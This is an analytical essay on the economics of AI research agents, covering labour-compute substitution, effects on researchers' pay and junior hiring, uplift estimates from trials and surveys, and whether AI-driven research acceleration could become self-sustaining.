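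Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the data they wanted from laboratories. Their version would give each team random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because that would be expensive, they suggested using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

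σ would be hard to measure with the survey, because doubling the number of researchers raises output only slightly more at σ = 2 than at σ = 0.5, and few managers could judge their team's progress precisely enough to notice the difference. A tenfold increase in labour would make the difference much easier to detect, and a laboratory can arrange such an increase far more easily with agents than with people.

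If an experiment used ten times as many agents, but they all abandoned good ideas after one small test, they would achieve little more than the original group. The result would look like a shortage of compute, although the agents' poor judgement had caused it. Repeating the trial with skilled researchers directing some of the teams would help to distinguish the two causes.

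## Which workers lose work and which do not

The value of an additional researcher to a laboratory depends on whether its agents can do that researcher's whole job. If they can, each researcher adds less as agents get cheaper, even though the laboratory produces more. If agents can do only some of the tasks, a researcher who can do the others may become much more valuable.

### What one more researcher adds

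In the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 researchers and 1,000 units of compute, agents can do everything people do, and c is the compute needed to run the equivalent of one researcher. The last two columns show how much output rises with one more researcher or one more unit of compute.

| c | Total output | One more researcher adds | One more unit of compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 1.58 | 0.16 |
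| 5 | 335 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 424 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 550 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As c falls from 10 to 1, output rises by 74 percent, but a researcher adds only a third as much as before, because research labour becomes plentiful while the laboratory has the same number of chips to test ideas. Compute becomes three times as valuable because each unit can run more agents.

With agents at c = 1, researchers also no longer become more valuable as the laboratory buys more chips, because one more researcher would add 0.50 regardless of compute. Without agents, doubling the laboratory's compute would raise what one more researcher adds from 1.58 to 2.24.

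The result is very different in Tadepalli's model, where research tasks complement one another and agents can do only a share α of them. The next table again assumes 100 researchers, with agents that can do the work of either 300 or 3,000 people.

| Share agents can do (α) | One more researcher adds (agents = 300) | One more researcher adds (agents = 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
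| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 9.47 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7.30 |

With agent labour of 300, a researcher is most valuable when agents can do half the tasks, because the tasks that only people can do then limit the laboratory's output. When agents can do 75 percent, agents and people are equally useful at the margin, and a researcher adds no more than before the laboratory had agents. Researchers could therefore gain in value for years, then lose all of that gain while agents learn another quarter of the tasks. With ten times as many agents, a researcher's peak value is higher and comes when agents can do about 82 percent of the tasks.

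These figures assume that every researcher can switch to the tasks that agents cannot do. Suppose instead that agents can do half the tasks and 50 of the 100 researchers can do only those. One more researcher of that kind would add 0.06. One who could do the other tasks would add 3.06, which is 49 times as much and about three times what a researcher added before the agents.

### Why scarce compute can keep people employed

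Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, people may keep their jobs because there is not enough compute to do everything with AI. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) bases this argument on comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

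In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The total is $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing. The human therefore keeps the job despite producing only a fifth as much value as the AI would in it.

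Laboratories face the same choice when a debugging task would use chips that a valuable experiment needs. Fortune (2026) reported in April that even research teams at Nvidia, which designs the chips, have trouble getting enough. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called dividing up the company's chips "pain and suffering".

Smith argues that this will matter however cheap compute becomes, though technologists often reply that it won't. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society demands more of AI, so using AI on a minor task always means giving up something better. But the argument needs a limit that applies to AI and not to people, such as compute. Energy is not such a limit, because people need it too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed once motor vehicles made better use of the land and human effort that horses required.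 Smith therefore claims only that well-paid work for everyone is possible, and favours some restriction on data centres so that AI does not take the land and energy people need.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman objects that the principle of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very strong. One that matters for research is that adding a person uses nothing except that person's time. But a researcher who runs a poor experiment also uses chips, and somebody has to read the results. If the person's ideas are worth less than the chips needed to test them, the laboratory is better off without that person, whatever their comparative advantage.

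### Pay and the compute a worker saves

The doctor in Smith's example has a job, but the hour is worth only $200. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what people would earn in an economy where AI can do all work, given enough compute, and where compute keeps growing. In the simplest version, with one kind of worker, output and pay are:

$$\text{output} = p\,(Q + mH) \qquad\qquad \text{pay} = p \times m$$

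Q is the economy's compute, H is the number of workers, m is the compute needed to replace one worker, and p is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker is worth the compute they save. The same rule holds for the laboratory in the first example whenever it uses agents. At c = 5, one more researcher adds 1.12, five times the 0.22 that one more unit of compute adds.

Workers differ in practice, so Restrepo values each by the most compute-intensive task they can do. Some tasks may stay entirely with people, but these pay less than automation would cost, since otherwise they would be automated. The human doctor does a fifth of what a gigaflop can do, and a gigaflop is worth $2,000 in engineering. Replacing the doctor would therefore cost $400 an hour, which is more than the $200 the doctor produces.

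Workers' share of income is mH/(Q + mH), which falls towards zero as compute grows. If researchers and owners of compute each received what they add to output, the researchers' share in the laboratory example would fall from half at c = 10 to 9 percent at c = 1.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 at their peak. At the low end, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, workers' share would therefore start out very high. An agent may need much less, and then the share would fall sooner.

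Both economists expect people to keep working, but they differ on pay. Smith thinks pay could rise very high in a rich society, with people paying $2,000 to see a doctor. In Restrepo's main model, pay stops growing because the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant. Pay keeps growing in a second version, where AI also does scientific research and better technology makes every unit of compute more productive. In one case of that version, compute, technology and pay each grow by 10 percent a year and output grows by about 20 percent, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero even though their pay rises without limit.

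Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. This protects workers as a group, though not every worker, and the argument fails if the people in the zone need a resource that AI also uses. Researchers are in that position because their experiments need the same chips as the agents. In the laboratory example, they could go back to adding 1.58 each only if their experiments got back all 1,000 units of compute.

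OpenAI's figures imply that eight hours of agent time cost at least $570 in October, compared with at least $300 in August by the same calculation. If the true cost was close to this minimum, an agent that could do a researcher's whole job at the same speed would cap the researcher's pay at roughly $570 a day, compared with the $952 that an expert in *TasteVal* cost. The cap would be twice as high if chips were worth twice as much in their best use. Agents in October could not do the whole job.

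How suddenly pay changes depends on what is holding automation back. If companies know how to automate a task but lack the compute, they do it gradually, starting with whatever needs the least compute, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for a better model, a single release can let them automate a whole task, and pay drops abruptly for workers who have nothing else to move to. AI laboratories seem to be held back partly by compute and partly by model ability. Their chips are scarce, but coding agents went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code to more than 80 percent in about 15 months.

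### When it pays to cut staff and buy chips

Agent compute can already cost more than a salary. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher's October rate of agent use would cost $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and the 90th percentile's would cost $5.75 million. A researcher paid $150 an hour for 2,000 hours costs $300,000. OpenAI's own chip costs are probably lower than public prices, but the sums are large enough for a company to consider employing fewer people so that it can pay for compute.

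Whether that would increase research depends on what the people do. Suppose one researcher-equivalent of agent labour needs five H100s running all year, which costs $109,500 at $2.50 per chip-hour. For the example with 100 researchers and agent labour of 300, the table shows how much more agent labour would make up for losing one researcher who can do any task.

| Share agents can do (α) | Extra agent labour needed | Yearly cost of the chips |
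|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 112 | $12.3 million |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | $1.03 million |
| 0.75 | 1 | $110,000 |

At α = 0.25 or 0.5, a laboratory that dismissed a researcher and spent the salary on chips would lose output. At α = 0.75, it could replace the researcher for little more than a third of the salary. The calculation leaves out the extra experiments that agents would run, which would make replacement more expensive.

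The laboratory also has to be able to buy the chips. If suppliers have none left, dismissing people saves money but adds no compute, and the laboratory loses whatever those people contributed to its research. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips therefore has less reason to cut researchers than one that can rent as many as it likes.

When a company cuts staff to pay for data centres, the cost of AI has caused the dismissals, but agents may be unable to do any of the dismissed people's work. A company with falling sales might also prefer to blame AI. An announcement that mentions AI is therefore weak evidence that agents have replaced anyone. Better evidence would be that the company still gets the same work done and that its agents now do it.

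### Research scientists

Frontier laboratories have been hiring rapidly. Tadepalli uses a staff growth rate of 0.86 a year, which means that the number of employees multiplies by about 2.4 each year. The rate covers past years and includes people outside research, so it cannot show whether laboratories now hire fewer scientists than they would without agents.

Their spending on compute grew even faster, about 3.7-fold a year, so compute spending per employee rose by more than half each year. If labour and experiments have equal weight, that alone would make an additional researcher about 25 percent more valuable each year, as long as agents could not do the job. Growth in compute can therefore raise researchers' pay for years before it starts to limit it.

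Scientists with unusually good judgement stand to gain the most. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. A scientist whose decisions made that compute 1 percent more productive would be worth $90 million a year, or twice that if the budget doubled. Companies therefore have good reason to pay a few people a great deal, even though they cannot measure anyone's judgement that precisely. Scientists who mainly carry out other people's plans do not benefit in the same way, because agents can increasingly do that work.

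Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. Its very rough guess is that laboratories use about 60 percent of their compute to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and only 10 percent for experiments. Running AI researchers would take compute from the experiments.

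Inference Magazine's conclusion is too strong if research labour is also scarce. In the first example, agents are only as good as people, yet the laboratory still gains 6 percent by running them at c = 5. The conclusion would hold at c = 10 or above, or if the laboratory already had far more good ideas than it could test. The argument is also stronger against agents that propose new projects than against agents that write code or stop failed runs, which can save compute.

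Most of the evidence in late 2026 still suggests that scientists will keep the central part of their work, although they may well do it in smaller teams. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI calls people "still central" to AI development. Anthropic says people have a comparative advantage in research taste and judgement "for now". Agents in the shadow evaluations could run hundreds of experiments but failed to design good ones. Cunningham and colleagues also list a lack of taste among the reasons human labour could remain a bottleneck.

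### Engineers and infrastructure staff

According to Anthropic, its employees usually start by carrying out tasks somebody else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With more experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do the first two kinds of work, so people still need to supply the goal but not the method.

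As a result, research engineers spend more time directing and reviewing work, and much less time programming. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude writes it as well as they do. Whether engineers lose their jobs depends on how much code the company wants. If agents do 90 percent of the work on each change, the company needs a tenth as much engineering time to make the same number of changes, but just as much as before to make ten times as many.

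The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge has probably absorbed some of the time that agents saved.

Engineers whose work has a quick automatic test are the most exposed to losing work. People who write the code that serves models to users are in a better position for now, because OpenAI's agents completed only 25 percent of those tasks without help. That advantage may not last, since completion rates on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled between March and October.

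Engineers can also lose satisfaction or skill without losing their jobs. One Anthropic employee describes days when it seems that "nothing I do matters, everything is automated". On other days everything breaks, and the employee no longer understands what they have been working on. This is one person's account, but losing that understanding is a real problem for a company that relies on engineers to notice when agents are wrong.

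The loss of tasks is easier to see among staff who help colleagues with broken experiments. Agents have taken over part of this work, so fewer researchers at OpenAI now bring these staff questions. However, the team that stopped its office hours had other work to do, and agents have given infrastructure engineers more new code to deal with. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that anyone was dismissed as a result.

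### Junior programmers

Agents are best at the well-specified tasks that companies usually give to beginners. A company may therefore keep its experienced programmers and stop hiring beginners. Nobody loses a job in that case, so the change would not appear in dismissal figures.

The best evidence on hiring covers young workers in many occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks GPT-4 judged a language model could help with.

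Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The study's main result is that employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

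Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no widespread loss of jobs to AI, though young people have had more trouble getting hired.

How people use AI in an occupation also matters. The study used data on conversations with Claude to separate uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. Holding other kinds of use constant, employment of young workers was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. Uses that help a person do a task had no clear effect on young workers' employment, and employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher where these uses were common.

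One possible reason is that AI is good at knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has. Experienced workers also rely on what they learned from practice. If so, companies that stop hiring beginners may later run short of experienced workers with the judgement that agents lack.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Fortune (2026) reports that critics questioned the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in 2025. One alternative explanation was the rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and it was almost unchanged when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

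Allowing for education cut the gap from 18 points to 9. In a larger set of firms, it cut the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so the gap may reflect a weak market for graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their education. Or graduates may be exposed to AI because of their education, in which case allowing for it removes part of AI's real effect.

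The gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations also began to move before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The most exposed group gained about 13 points on the least exposed up to mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release and are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued long after the earlier gain was gone.

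The gap is smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points among ADP's firms but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate is statistically compatible with zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and includes few new businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize the results in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), where they call the patterns descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

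Studies from elsewhere are also mixed. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Openings for young Canadians also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline in Canada.

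Hiring can fall without a fall in headcount. If 20 of a firm's 100 employees leave each year, it has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only ten leave, it hires ten, so young people find half as many openings even though the firm has eliminated no jobs.

The American data fit this pattern. Both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the gap comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one partial exception, a study of California by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

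The 19 percent figure covers other workers as well as programmers. Removing computer occupations from the data barely changes the results, and removing technology firms makes the gap only slightly smaller. This suggests that the pattern extends well beyond software and that a slump confined to technology hiring does not explain it. For the same reason, a 2022 US tax change that made software development more expensive is unlikely to explain it.

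Base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT came out, though the difference has since shrunk. That may be weak evidence about demand. If a company usually hires one beginner at $80,000 and another at $120,000, and then hires only the second, average starting pay rises from $100,000 to $120,000 even though nobody got a raise. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay at technology companies.

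AI laboratories are mostly young, fast-growing companies, so they may differ from the firms in this study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. A laboratory could double its staff and still hire fewer beginners than it would have without agents.

### Academics with little compute

University researchers usually have far fewer chips than industry researchers. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of US AI researchers by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, found evidence against the common belief that compute is the main barrier to their work. The survey predates the wide use of research agents. Agents also need compute to run, so a shortage could matter more now.

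Funding for a university project goes mostly to people. In *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, Lemire (2026) describes a professor who writes a research plan and uses the grant to hire graduate students to carry it out. If the plan is good, Lemire argues, it would also serve as instructions for an AI, so access to the best models will matter more than having many paid students. Lemire expects more discoveries by researchers working alone and finds it increasingly hard to justify large groups of students on one project. The total number of researchers could still grow if demand for research grows.

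The shadow evaluations suggest this is premature for AI research. The agents in those tests received only a question, while Lemire's professor supplies a whole plan, which should help. But an agent following a plan still has to decide what a failed experiment means, which was one of the things the agents did worst.

Students are also cheap compared with laboratory staff. If a student costs a grant $60,000 a year, the same money would pay for 24,000 H100-hours at $2.50 each, or 20 of the $3,000 model budgets that agents received in the shadow evaluations. An agent therefore has to be much cheaper to displace a student than to displace a researcher on $300,000. Replacing the student would also remove someone training to become a researcher, a loss not included in a cost comparison.

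Compute determines how much an academic gains by moving to industry. Suppose a university has 100 researchers and 100 units of compute, which is a tenth of the compute at the laboratory in the first example. Without agents, one more researcher adds 0.50 at the university and 1.58 at the laboratory, so the laboratory can offer much higher pay. If agents can do everything researchers do and c falls to 1, a researcher adds 0.50 in either place, and the laboratory's extra chips no longer give it a reason to outbid the university. If agents still lack judgement, the advantage of working where the chips are could grow.

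## How much faster research goes

Agents that speed up programming speed up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also do other work and their experiments still need chips.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on reading, planning and interpreting results. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the work becomes g times as fast, the speedup of the whole is:

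$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However fast the coding becomes, the speedup in this example stays below twofold, because the other 20 hours of work remain. For a fourfold speedup, agents would have to take over more than three-quarters of the work.

Anthropic has already run into limits of this kind. Besides the backlog in code review, its staff now come up with far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

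### What eight times as much code implies

The 1.8 figure is based on the assumption that researchers do the same mix of work as before, but the mix has clearly changed at Anthropic. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. If code and other work had to stay in proportion, saving all the coding time could at most double the amount of both.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold increase implies for uplift, the number of times more that a person produces with AI than without it. In the simplest version, uplift is:

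$$U = M^{\beta}$$

M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or 2.83. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code.

This version sets the elasticity of substitution to 1. Here σ measures how well extra code makes up for a lack of other work, whereas in earlier sections it compared labour with experiments. Kwa also tried other values, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as possible:

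| σ between code and other work | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* puts uplift within 3 percent of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. Uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. At σ = 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers move most of their time away from coding. To produce eight times the code in the time left, they have to write it 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time. At σ = 2, extra code is more valuable and researchers spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller speedup per hour explains the same output.

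The cancellation occurs only because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is roughly proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e². If code output rose to 20 times its old level, uplift by the same formulas would be 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so uplift will be harder to estimate from later figures for code output.

The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend on code. At σ = 1, uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median answer among people Kwa had asked.

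The new code may also be worth less per line. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold and lowers uplift to about 2.1. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5. A colleague, Nate Rush, objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush suggests that the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold after discounting wordy and nearly useless code, which would put uplift at only 1.6. But if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

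### From faster researchers to faster research

If a laboratory's researchers work four times as fast but its experimental compute stays the same, its research output grows less than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is also one third, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1, quadrupling labour multiplies output by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

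The next table shows other cases. The last column uses a labour weight of 0.55, which Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Increase in labour | Weight 1/3, σ = 0.5 | Weight 1/3, σ = 1 | Weight 1/3, σ = 2 | Weight 0.55, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 2.83 times | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 4 times | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.78 | 2.14 |
| 8 times | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.59 | 3.14 |

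An uplift of 2.83 therefore makes research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement, in its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, that AI's effect was "well short of" a lasting doubling of the company's pace of progress. Doubling the pace would require about 3.5 times the labour at a weight of 0.55, and eight times at a weight of one third.

Compute is also growing, and Kwa finds the combination alarming. If compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5, total research input grows by a factor of 8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55, or about 5.1. Some of that increase would only make up for ideas becoming harder to find, as past growth in compute has done.

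### What the controlled trials found

The first trial found that AI tools slowed developers down. From February to June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, according to a later update on the research (METR 2026). Those tools were much weaker than today's agents, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

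METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up the work. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more), but both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to one hour each but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 27 percent of the time over all ten tasks, but the trial would show no saving if the developer held back those three.

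METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

Comparing two models makes it possible to measure speedup without asking anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The task suits agents because it has a clear goal and success is measured by running time, so the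 speedup for research as a whole is probably smaller.

### What researchers report

Survey estimates are larger than the trial results. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI let them produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question, and work 3 times as fast. On one of the value questions, the median estimate was 1.3 times as much value for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

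Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

AI increases the speed of research more than its value because it changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week with AI. Thirty hours go to important work that would have taken 45 hours by hand. The other ten go to an interactive dashboard that would have taken 75 hours by hand but is worth only as much as ten hours of important work done by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But the output is worth 55 hours of important work done by hand, or about 1.4 times what the researcher would have produced in a week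 without AI.

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. Respondents still had to imagine a month of work without AI, and people judge this badly. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may lean towards enthusiasts, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

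Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the fourfold figure, read literally, means Anthropic would gain as much from Claude as from having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without burning out. At a labour weight of 0.55, a fourfold gain would have more than doubled the pace of research, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own view of its overall pace. The conflict disappears if the weight is one third, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff overestimated their gains or compute limited the benefits.

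### More experiments per person

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research than the number of lines of code. OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025. The figure reached a record high in August 2026, but OpenAI does not separate the effect of coding agents from the effect of having more chips.

Extra chips alone could produce such a record. Suppose each experimenter has 1,000 chip-hours a week and a typical experiment uses 100, so each can run ten. If the company triples its chips and doubles its experimenters, each has 1,500 chip-hours and can run 15 experiments without any help from agents. If agents also make it easy to set up small trials of 50 chip-hours, each experimenter can run 30, though a small trial may teach less than a large one. The average also leaves out people who ran no experiments, so it can fall when agents help a manager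 run a first experiment.

OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. The speedup is hard to estimate even with access to a company's internal data. After its October review of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them.

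### Whether discoveries are coming faster

If AI makes research much faster, results should appear more often. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in software security:

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Counted up to |
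|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | June 24 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 |

Serious vulnerabilities increased less than minor ones. Total disclosures rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10 percent. That number may still grow, because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

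Mathematics has probably sped up too. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. By August, mathematicians using AI, and in one case an OpenAI model, had settled three problems or parts of problems from well-known lists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports a far bigger result from November, a proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists METR used.

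METR found no clear acceleration in progress on making algorithms more efficient, the field closest to AI research. It followed seven long-running efforts, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, a chess engine and a prize for compressing text. The chess engine, Stockfish, has gained a steady 50 or so rating points a year since 2013. An AI system cut the image-recognition record by 23 percent, but some earlier improvements were about as large. Only five NanoGPT records credit AI, and they account for a fairly small share of the progress.

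METR suggests several reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent more money on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or that work may suit language models better. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, and at least some limit how much their public models can help with frontier AI research. The efforts METR followed are also old, so the remaining gains may be harder to find. If so, research could have become faster even though the rate of improvement stayed steady.

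Company announcements suggest that a large gain on one component can have a small effect overall. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system made an important kernel 23 percent faster, which reduced the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1 percent. Amdahl's law implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of training time.

AI models have been improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. The acceleration could have come from one productive idea and the compute companies put into it, so it does not show that agents have made research faster.

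### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026 of how far AI was from self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (g_A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (g_R). They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

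The last, ε_{C,A}, is how much more capable models become as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute.

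The middle quantity, ε_{R,C}, is how much research effort increases for each extra ECI point. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the ECI rises by 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. If research effort grows by 15.4 percent per point, it also doubles, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate as ideas become harder to find. At 9 percent per point, effort rises by only about half, and growth slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

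The estimate of 9 percent per point comes from Anthropic's staff poll. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies did not clearly show any productivity gain from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the increase per point is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent. The poll was about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so even the number of points is approximate.

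Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and note that a gain in labour raises research effort by less because labour is only one of its inputs. Applying a labour share of one third gives much lower figures:

| Assumed gain in productivity | Increase per ECI point | Increase if labour is a third of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's poll) | 8.7% | 2.9% |
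| 2 times (top of METR's survey) | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey) | 2.1% | 0.7% |

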